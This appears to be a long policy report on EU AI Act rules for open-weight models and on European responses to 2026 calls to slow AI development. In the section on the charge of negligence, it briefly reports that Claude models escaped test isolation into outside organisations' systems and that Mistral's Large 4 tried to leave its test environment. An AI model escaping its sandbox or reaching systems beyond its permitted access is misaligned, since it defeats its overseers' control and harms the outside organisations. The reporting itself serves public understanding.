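H Company's computer-using agents and Multiverse's coding models come closest to the abilities that worry governments, because both can help in an attack. Most of that ability comes from the foreign base models, which were already free to download. Their releases would therefore usually count as ignoring a limit, unless the European version performs much better than the original at dangerous tasks.

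If another government adopted the top-ten condition from China's draft, the rule might apply to FLUX 3 Image Klein. The model runs on a gaming computer, but its developer says it ranks first among open image models.

A limit would affect companies that build on foreign weights sooner than those that train their own, because the first group might get no successors to the Qwen and gpt-oss models they use now. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told the same German summit in November that the next generation of American and Chinese models would not reach Europe because governments increasingly treat AI as a weapon, krone.at reported. He sells a European alternative, so he has reason to stress the danger. If he is right, H Company could switch to Mistral's models, but it would probably lose some performance while Chinese open models remain ahead.

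Moving away from American hardware would be much harder. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 Image Klein on Nvidia's GB200 systems and optimised it for Nvidia's software, and Nvidia is also a shareholder. In June 2026 the company became a founding member of Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition for robotics models, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics*. Kyutai used Nvidia chips through Scaleway, a French cloud provider that belongs to Niel's group. Nearly all these developers distribute their weights through Hugging Face, an American company that Nvidia is buying. They could post the files elsewhere within a day, but replacing the chips would take years.

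## How the EU AI Act treats open models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act does not ban publishing a model's weights, but it imposes duties on developers. Which duties apply to an open model depends on whether it is general-purpose, whether its licence counts as free and open-source, and whether it carries systemic risk. A free and open-source licence exempts developers from some duties, but not if the model carries systemic risk. Models with systemic risk are also the ones that a limit agreed between the United States and China would be most likely to cover.

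### The 2023 compromise

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and the Council were amending the text, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for binding duties on "foundation models", including open ones. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the danger lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for light rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, had campaigned against strict ones.

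Members of the Parliament and many AI researchers replied that rules on applications alone would burden the wrong firms, because a company building a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the model's training or repair its flaws. This argument is particularly strong for open weights. A regulator can monitor how a hospital or a bank uses AI, but it can't monitor everyone who downloads a model's weights, and only the developer can act before the weights are public. But the three governments had a point about cost, because a fixed compliance bill weighs more on a start-up than on Google.

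Negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models on 8 December 2023. Modest transparency duties apply to all of these models, though open models are exempt from some of them, and safety duties apply only to the most powerful models. The agreement kept the codes proposed in the joint paper, but the duties they explain are now enforced with fines. President Macron still complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent. When Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the Parliament asked whether a campaign for European champions had helped an American company.

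### Whether the model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a numerical indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

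The indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, so most of Kyutai's speech models fall outside the rules. Kyutai's voice assistant, Moshi, is harder to classify. It can talk about most subjects, and the compute for its language model and one pass over its audio adds up to about 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold. If Moshi qualifies, Kyutai has until 2 August 2027 to comply because it published the model before the duties began on 2 August 2025. Image generators such as FLUX can also qualify, but Black Forest Labs does not publish the information needed to estimate their compute.

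The duties begin when a provider first makes the model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid. Offering it through an API counts, as does offering it for download. Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October, so the model was on the market 23 days before anyone could download it.

This timing matters because the Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards as the life of a single model. Under that reading, a provider that publishes the weights of a model it already hosts is not placing a new model on the market and does not have to file again. However, the guidelines expect providers of systemic-risk models to do thorough risk work before "key decisions in the lifecycle". Publishing weights is surely such a decision, although the Commission does not name it as one.

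### Whether the licence is free and open-source

Under Article 53 of the Act, if a model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public, its provider does not have to draw up technical documentation for the AI Office or information for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), a provider of such a model that is based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

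| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, whatever its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers from outside | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
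| Safety duties under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers reasoned that publishing a model already makes public much of what the documentation would contain. They still required a copyright policy and a training data summary from every developer because almost nothing about the training text can be learned from the weights.

The guidelines define "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying, and the provider may require little more than credit and distribution under comparable terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids distribution, or requires a separate agreement once a company has more than a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A provider may also verify who is downloading, as long as it does not discriminate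 unfairly, for instance by country of origin. If a foreign government asked a European developer to withhold its weights from particular nationalities, the developer might therefore lose its open-source status by agreeing.

Several of the licences described in earlier sections fail this test, including Black Forest Labs' non-commercial terms and its "Kommunity License", whose conditions depend on a company's revenue. The 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, released under Apache 2.0, passes.

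inno3's *Open source and AI*, an analysis by a French consultancy, criticises the Act's definition as minimal, since it guarantees neither access to the training data nor any practical chance of reproducing the model. It expects "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms deals with much of the second complaint. The first still stands. Large 3, whose training data is undisclosed, meets the Commission's licence conditions just as well as Apertus, whose data others can rebuild.

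### Whether the model carries systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model is automatically classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This presumption suits hosted services better than open weights, because users of open weights do not register.

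Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the training compute before the main run starts and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. They must report the figure to two significant digits and explain how they calculated it, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. 8-bit operations count the same as 16-bit ones, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by training at lower precision.

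However, when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, the compute that trained the larger model does not count toward the total. Compute used to generate private synthetic data for the small model does count, but it is usually much less. A laboratory could therefore transfer much of a powerful model's ability to a model well below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then have to notice the model and use its designation power.

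A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission looks at benchmark results and at how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept safeguards as a reason for leaving the category, because a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. This matters for open models because users can remove the safeguards. If the Commission accepts the argument, it can reverse its decision when the facts change.

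What counts as "most advanced" changes over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2024 and may be well behind it now. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It could copy the compute threshold of a US–China limit this way, without a full legislative revision of the Act. That would change only which models have safety duties and would not forbid anyone to publish their weights.

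The open-source relief does not extend to models with systemic risk, because publishing a model shows regulators how it is built but does not reduce the harm it can do. Under Recital 104 of the Act, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a systemic-risk model from its obligations.

### Safety duties once the weights are public

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against attack (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

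The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, describes how providers can meet these obligations. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is meant for systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce their fines. Other providers have to show that they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information.

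Under the safety chapter, signatories must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, test the model against that level, and report the result to the AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, they must act, which may mean keeping the model off the market. This is the closest thing in EU practice to a rule against releasing a dangerous model, but because each signatory sets its own level, two companies could judge the same weights differently.

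Publishing a model's weights changes what each duty can achieve. Evaluation is still useful if the developer tests what a hostile user could turn the model into with further training. After release, the developer can keep testing its own copy, but it can't fix copies that others have downloaded.

Developers of open models have to reduce risk almost entirely before publication, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Code calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and takes the method of release into account. It lists staged access, including withholding the weights at first, as an example of a safeguard. Mistral's private testing in October was similar. Mistral presented the three weeks as a way to work with cybersecurity companies and public authorities, so there is no good evidence that the Act caused the delay.

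Incident reporting works less well for open models. A company that hosts a model can find misuse in its own logs, but the developer of a downloaded model has to learn of it from victims, security researchers or the press. The developer must still report incidents, but may have very little to report even when the harm is serious.

The security duty is mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights, so it largely disappears once they are public. Under the Code, the protections last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model that is less capable than some other downloadable model is exempt from the start. A provider can therefore have less to do if it publishes a dangerous model than if it keeps the model on a server.

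### Large 4, Apertus and a model built on Qwen

Large 4 is plainly a general-purpose model, but its licence probably isn't free and open-source in the Act's sense because of the hosting clause. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases". KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026) calls the licence more generous than many had feared, and for most users it is. Mistral might argue that the clause affects only a small group of cloud companies, but that argument looks weak because the guidelines allow restrictions that protect the public, and this one protects Mistral's income. If the licence doesn't qualify, Mistral must provide the technical documentation and the information for other developers whether or not the model carries systemic risk. KIberblick reported that a detailed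 technical report was still to come when the weights appeared. Publishing that report is a separate matter, since the Act lets providers give their documentation to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model without making it public.

It is less certain whether Large 4 carries systemic risk. The hardware figures suggest a total of 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if that estimate is 30 per cent too high, its low end is still slightly above the threshold. If Mistral reached a similar estimate, it should have notified the Commission before the main training run began. It may have done so privately, since providers do not have to publish the notification. No notification is public, and news.at found no risk classification in the company's documents.

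Mistral would have a reasonable case for rebuttal, since Large 4 trails the best closed models and several Chinese open models on general benchmarks. Its advertising would make that case harder to argue, because the company has claimed state-of-the-art cybersecurity results among open models and better results than some closed models on certain visual tasks. Mistral also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, news.at reported. The Commission could accept that Large 4 is behind the best models overall and still worry about its cybersecurity ability. If Mistral did not notify or its rebuttal failed, it would have to meet all four safety duties, and its signature on the Code would also commit it to the safety chapter.

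Apertus is a simpler case for now. It is a general-purpose model with a permissive licence, and its larger version has used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Swiss universities that provide it are therefore exempt from the documentation requirements and from appointing an EU representative, and they have already published far more about its training data than the required summary. They might argue that a free research release is not a commercial activity, but they advertise compliance with the Act, so they do not appear to rely on that argument.

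Apertus 2.0 could lose the relief for open models if it is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training was already under way in October, and if the team planned to exceed that threshold, the Commission would have expected a notification before training began. The project would also need a representative in the EU, full documentation and a much more rigorous safety evaluation than the manual tests of its first release. The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, so the Swiss partners would have to decide which institution is the coordinator. In its guidelines, the Commission promises "particular consideration" to developers that, like the Swiss team, had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, especially so that they can release on time.

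H Company's Holo models are fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba is the provider of Qwen because uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU places it on the market. H Company becomes the provider of its version only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk one.

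Suppose that H Company fine-tunes an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and does not know how much compute Alibaba used. By the Commission's formula, it would reach the line at

D ≈ (3.3 × 10^22) ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^11 tokens.

That is 800 billion tokens, more than a third of the text Kyutai used to train a model of the same size from scratch. Teaching a model to operate a computer should take only a small fraction of that. H Company has not published a figure that would confirm this, but it is most likely not the provider and so has no duties under this part of the Act. If it were the provider, its duties would cover only the modification, and the open-source exemptions would not apply to its largest models, which are licensed for research only.

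The one-third compute threshold spares small developers paperwork and makes sense for most fine-tuning. It works badly for safety, because undoing a model's safeguards usually takes far less than a third of the original compute. A company that took a Chinese model with reduced cyber abilities, trained those abilities back in and published the result would probably also stay below the threshold. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, since the compute figure is only an indicator and the underlying test includes changes in systemic risk. It has not explained how it would recognise such a case, and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold.

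If Alibaba clearly excluded the EU from Qwen's licence, a European company that built the model into a product and sold it in the EU would then count as the provider of the whole model. A new release limit could have the same effect if it led foreign developers to exclude Europe from their licences.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test models itself, ask a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine providers. The flat maximum fine of €15 million is more than 3 per cent of turnover for any company with annual turnover below €500 million. It would equal half a per cent of Mistral's September funding round.

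The spokesman's warning of a recall in September 2026 therefore had a legal basis in Article 93, but for published weights the measure applies only to the provider. People who have already downloaded the file aren't providers unless they modify it heavily, and the guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as the provider, not the site that hosts it. The Commission therefore can't use the Act to order anyone to delete the remaining copies. The hosting clause in Mistral's licence would help a little, because companies that sell access to Large 4 have contracts with Mistral, and Mistral could end them if those contracts allow it. It has no similar power over companies that run Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

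The Commission could intervene much more effectively before a model's weights are public. Its new powers include evaluation before release, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission should know about a large model months in advance if the developer has notified it, but the Act has no waiting period, so a provider that has given notice can publish without approval. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. With Large 4, it had 23 days between the preview and the release of the weights, which was not enough for a careful test of cyber abilities without a head start. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers began.

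So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq describes two sets of requests in late August. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably correct that the larger group was asked about copyright and training data, the two areas in which an open licence gives no exemption.

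Systemic-risk providers also had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He described supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Companies that build on other developers' models can now also report problems to the office. For open-weight models, these channels may be a better source of information on misuse than the developer. Published accounts up to early December describe no fine, restriction or recall of a model.

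The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, left the rules for general-purpose models essentially unchanged. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties of model providers and the power to fine them among the provisions that already apply. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also reports that the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

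The Omnibus added one ban that could affect open image models. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that since 2 December, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaches by model providers. The ban applies to AI systems, which clearly include a website offering a FLUX variant for making such images but may not include a bare file of weights. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines, which may clarify how far the ban applies to developers of the underlying models.

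### Whether the Act already limits releases

The Act is already a European release limit in a narrow sense, because anyone who publishes a systemic-risk model must first test it and deal with the risks, and the Commission can act against a provider that does not. But the Act sets no capability threshold above which weights must stay private, and no authority has to approve a release. A developer that follows the Code decides what level of risk is acceptable and judges whether its model meets it.

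The Act would therefore be a poor European counterpart to a US–China limit that stopped releases above a fixed threshold. The Commission could raise or lower its compute threshold to match, press for a stricter Code, and make a code binding on everyone through an implementing act. But to stop a particular release, it would still need evidence about that model before the file went online, and the provider could challenge the decision in court.

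If the EU required only testing before publication, it would already have much of the law it needs. The weak points would be its small evaluation unit, the lack of a waiting period, and models that stay below the compute thresholds because they were made by distillation or modest fine-tuning. The EU could enlarge the unit with more money, but a mandatory waiting period would probably require an amendment to the Act. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 by the end of October, as promised, and no authority is known to have asked the company to wait.

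## European responses to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, a few weeks before Mistral presented Large 4, the chief executive of its American competitor Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to accept permanent independent evaluators inside their organisations. He wanted the leading developers to begin voluntarily, without waiting for legislation, and asked for an antitrust waiver so that they could develop safety measures together.

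A voluntary appeal from one company is very different from a limit agreed between governments, but it is the closest thing so far to a test of how Europe would respond to one, because European companies and governments had to respond publicly to an American proposal for restraint. Most did so within a week.

### Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face

Arthur Mensch replied on X on Monday 14 September. Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* reports that he told companies to keep up the pace in building their own models and AI systems, and promised that if they did, there would be no apocalypse for them. This was partly a sales pitch, since his company, Mistral, builds custom AI tools for other companies.

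Mistral took the risks more seriously in a statement to the news agency AFP. It acknowledged that models become powerful actors once they have tools and some freedom to act, and that careless use of AI agents had had serious consequences in recent months. It proposed suitable computing infrastructure, supervision and strict separation of access rights. It also accused unnamed rivals of pushing for rules that would favour them, saying that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position".

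That wording comes from *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026), a Reuters report of 18 September. In the same report, Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy company Proton, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate was irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up.

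Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, criticised any attempt to enforce a gap between the big laboratories and newcomers, saying that doing so with "arbitrary thresholds" would "chill open innovation at or near the frontier". His response bears more directly on a release limit than any other from September, because most conceivable limits need a threshold. His objection would apply whether a group of companies, the Commission or two foreign governments set the threshold.

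Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote on X that it was time "to accelerate", but he also endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators. The two positions are compatible, because an evaluator can report a model's capabilities without having the power to stop its release.

On 29 September, Mensch went further in a CNBC interview, reported in Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). He said the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" and that Mistral had no plans to slow down. He described the American lead as "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to close much of it. If he meant Large 4, which appeared a week later, the independent scores do not support that prediction.

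The charge of negligence has some support. Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into the real systems of outside organisations. Better isolation would have prevented them. However, Mistral later reported that Large 4 had also tried to go beyond its test environment. Mistral contained the model, which supports Mensch's view that good systems work, but the attempt shows that the behaviour isn't confined to his competitors' models. Mistral also can't require people who download the weights to use the monitoring he favours.

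### Governments and the Commission

Several governments responded on 14 September, according to Reuters' Heine. A spokesman for Germany's digital ministry said that halting development was neither realistic nor viable for Europe, because digital sovereignty required more AI development and innovation. But he also said that systems able to escape from test environments and get into other systems on their own would be an entirely new kind of threat and would need a new political response. Effective oversight, he said, would require both the United States and China to take part. Germany was raising the matter in the G7, but China isn't a member, so agreement there would not be enough by the ministry's own standard.

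Spain's minister for digital transformation, Óscar López, was the most open to limits. He told the public broadcaster TVE that those warning about AI seemed to want an international agreement to contain the risks, and he compared some of their proposals to nuclear non-proliferation agreements. He also criticised Trump for dismissing the warnings, but did not commit Spain to any of the proposals. The main non-proliferation treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. A similar arrangement for AI might disadvantage Europe by leaving the strongest models in American and Chinese hands.

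France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Reuters that the American companies were "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". He was already wary of the United States before Amodei's essay appeared. During his visit to San Francisco in early September, journalists asked him whether the Trump administration might use access to the best American models to pressure Europe. He answered with one word, "unpredictability", according to Стандарт's *Европа е в AI капан*.

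The European Commission responded by pointing to EU law. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU supported innovation but that companies must prove their services safe before people in the Union could use them. Two days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU's rules put it in a position to shape global efforts against the risks. Neither took a position on whether development should slow.

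In Britain, a spokesman for Prime Minister Andy Burnham welcomed the companies' new openness about risk. He said future measures should be based on evidence and target demonstrable risks, but that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be enough. A government that wants evidence first could still accept a limit if a testing body such as its own AI Security Institute showed that a particular model was dangerous, but it would be less likely to accept one based only on training compute.

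### Researchers and campaigners

Europeans have argued for limits on AI, although the Reuters report of 18 September quotes none who wanted the slowdown itself. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, signed a public statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

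Some critics of Amodei's plan did not oppose limits either. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called the plan "regulatory capture". He objected that a few large companies would define what is dangerous, choose the inspectors and claim an exemption from competition law, which he did not consider genuine regulation. His objection concerns who makes the rules, so rules from a public authority would largely answer it. It would apply only partly to a US–China limit, which governments would set, though not European ones.

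Other researchers doubt that Europe should try to build the largest language models, mostly for economic reasons. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich, quoted in taz's *Wo Deutschland mit KI punkten könnte*, argued that Europe would not achieve sovereignty by chasing such models and retraining them on its own data. He saw more promise in AI for industry and the physical world. If governments took his advice, few European models would be strong enough to undercut a limit, whatever the governments' policy on limits.

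### Testing the charge of self-interest

There are good reasons to suspect the American companies' motives. Anthropic was among the leaders, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would help it stay there. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock market listings at valuations approaching $1 trillion, and some specialists suspected them of seeking publicity. On 15 September the two companies and Google DeepMind announced that they were working on a body to supervise AI risks, which is close to what Kersting objected to. The charge also came from the United States, where David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic".

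However, OpenAI sometimes acted against its commercial interests. It postponed its listing, citing safety concerns, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. A company interested only in its market position would not usually withhold its newest product. These decisions are better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than the essay is, but they prove little about Anthropic's.

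The European critics had interests too. Mistral raised €3 billion that month from investors who were paying for faster growth. It also sells tools for monitoring agents, and it recommends such monitoring as part of the solution. Hugging Face depends on developers continuing to publish models. Lescure also had an interest, because Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, took part in Mistral's 2025 funding round.

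Each side benefits from the policy it supports, so motives can't show which is right. Mistral and Anthropic agree that agents with too much freedom are dangerous, but they disagree about whether developers should build more capable models more slowly or build them at full speed and contain them better.

### A voluntary slowdown and a binding limit

A company can sensibly reject a voluntary slowdown and still accept a law that also binds its competitors. If it slows down alone, it falls behind and the dangerous models appear anyway. A rule that covers everyone removes much of this problem, but its effect on a company that is already behind depends on how the rule is designed.

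Suppose a leading laboratory is 12 months ahead of a European one and both normally progress at the same speed. If progress is measured in months of work at that speed, the European laboratory starts at 0 and the leader at 12. The table shows where they would stand a year later.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the follower halves its speed | 24 | 6 | 18 |
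| Both halve their speed | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the leader halves its speed | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Neither may go beyond 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Lescure's charge applies to a rule that halves every company's speed. The gap would stay the same size, but a follower would need two years to cover it instead of one. Mistral would gain ground if only the leading companies slowed down, and it would gain the most under a fixed ceiling, because it could catch up while the leaders stood still. A European company that is behind therefore has a commercial reason to oppose a general slowdown and to tolerate a ceiling.

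This reasoning fails if the ceiling applies only to published weights. American companies could then keep improving their closed models and selling access to them, while Mistral would lose the feature that distinguishes its products. That would be the kind of enforced gap Brooks described.

In November 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act, Mensch wrote that Mistral believed in strict product-safety laws and that the voluntary commitments popular at the time had little value, according to FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique*. His refusal of a voluntary slowdown in 2026 is consistent with that. But he also opposed rules for the models themselves. He compared them to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people write malicious software in it, and argued that the law should ban only the malicious software. By the same argument, he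 would oppose a binding limit on releasing weights, even one that covered his rivals.

His company has been more accommodating in practice. Mistral opposed binding rules on models while the Act was being negotiated, but signed the Act's Code of Practice after those rules became law. That record may be the best available guide to how it would treat another binding rule.

Of the governments, only Germany's stated a condition, that the United States and China take part in oversight. An agreement between those two countries would meet that condition. The ministry's spokesman did not say whether Germany would follow rules that Washington and Beijing wrote without consulting it.

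### Building on foreign models

Many European leaders rejected a slowdown but did not plan to compete at the frontier. In September, senior EU leaders favoured building applications on foreign models over developing the most advanced models in Europe, according to the Romanian site DCNews, citing a Politico report.

Mensch attacked the strategy in an October column in Le Monde, which ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarised. He wrote that "serious people" in Europe believed open models made elsewhere would suffice, and called this "a fundamental error". Owners of closed models can raise prices, withdraw a version or cut off access, as Anthropic had to in June. Access returned, he wrote, but "nobody asked our opinion". CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, has an interest in a high estimate of what his remedy would cost, just as Mensch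 has in a low one. It put the cost of sovereign AI at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion.

Before that cut-off, Mensch had told the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". Xataka's *Solo dos años* (2026) reported his warning alongside estimates that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power, China 14 per cent and the EU 4.8 per cent. The June order made his argument more persuasive.

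#### Ecosia

European companies do not always choose European models. Ecosia, a Berlin-based search engine, decided in May 2026 to replace OpenAI's models with Mistral's. By early October it had dropped Mistral as well. Its founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Mistral's models were a year behind the competition and that its servers had been overloaded because Ecosia was too big a customer. He also objected to nuclear power in the French electricity supply and to Mistral's foreign investors, according to Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*.

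Ecosia turned to Melious, a German platform that hosts open models, including the Chinese families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Kroll said this had roughly halved costs and improved quality and performance. Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample offered Ecosia early access to Large 4, but Kroll did not seem willing to reconsider, according to Punto Informatico's *Ecosia abbandona Mistral, delusa dalla qualità dei modelli AI*. Kroll was milder in a later interview with EU-Startups, and presented the change as a move to open models from any country.

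Kroll's figures come from one customer, and Ecosia was comparing the Chinese models with Mistral's earlier ones, but the figures are consistent with benchmarks in which Chinese open models lead. When Politico asked whether companies should accept higher prices or worse performance for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch denied that they faced such a choice, though Mistral has sold access to GLM-5.3 since August.

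The arrangement gives Ecosia some of the independence that Mensch wants. Melious distributes requests among European providers, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off the copies of the models already running there. But improvements still depend on Chinese companies publishing new weights, and a US–China limit could stop that. Ecosia would then have to keep using ageing models or return to a European or American supplier.

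#### The Chinese draft seen from Europe

China's October draft would require export licences for the weights of the most advanced models. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wrote in El Español on 11 November that the draft ended any illusion of permanent access to advanced Chinese models on today's favourable terms. She expected foreigners to reach the restricted models only through Chinese cloud services, which could conflict with European data-residency rules and expose trade secrets. Her reading is stricter than that of the Chinese ministry, which promises automatic licences for open-source releases.

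García-Herrero also thought uncertainty about Chinese models could benefit European models that anyone can download. Mistral would therefore benefit from a limit that stopped new Chinese releases, as long as Europe did not adopt it too.

### Mensch's November warning and the German plan

At the German government's digital summit in Berlin on 2 November, Mensch said export controls might keep the next American and Chinese models from ever reaching Europe. He expected governments to impose the controls because they would class AI as a weapon of war, according to dpa's *KI als Kriegswaffe?*. He called it "absolutely critical" for Europe to have its own factory for reasoning models, and compared the scale of the task to building up civil nuclear power.

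Events up to then partly supported this. The June order and the October draft showed that both governments now treated advanced models as something to control at the border, but neither measure was a general ban on supplying Europe. Mensch also had an obvious interest in making a cut-off sound likely.

In Berlin he also called it a complete trap for Europe to specialise in industrial AI and leave the underlying models to others. He thought Europe had the talent but said it had a "balance-sheet problem", meaning too little capital and computing power.

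The German government presented its own plan at the same summit. A task force of ministries had drawn up 18 measures to make Germany a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030, according to dts's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). Germany would secure access to the world's leading models and strengthen European alternatives, especially with France and Canada. The state would also act as an early customer for European suppliers. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he wanted Europe to develop frontier models of its own.

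The November plan's most ambitious target is for Germany to help establish at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030. The government had already set a target of at least three frontier laboratories by 2028 in Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap* (2026), published in May, so the November plan appears to allow two more years. All federal measures in the roadmap depend on available budget funds. The roadmap measures success by the number of laboratories and the private capital they attract, and its description of the laboratories does not mention publishing weights. Laboratories under pressure to attract investors might well keep their best models closed, in which case they could not undercut a release limit.

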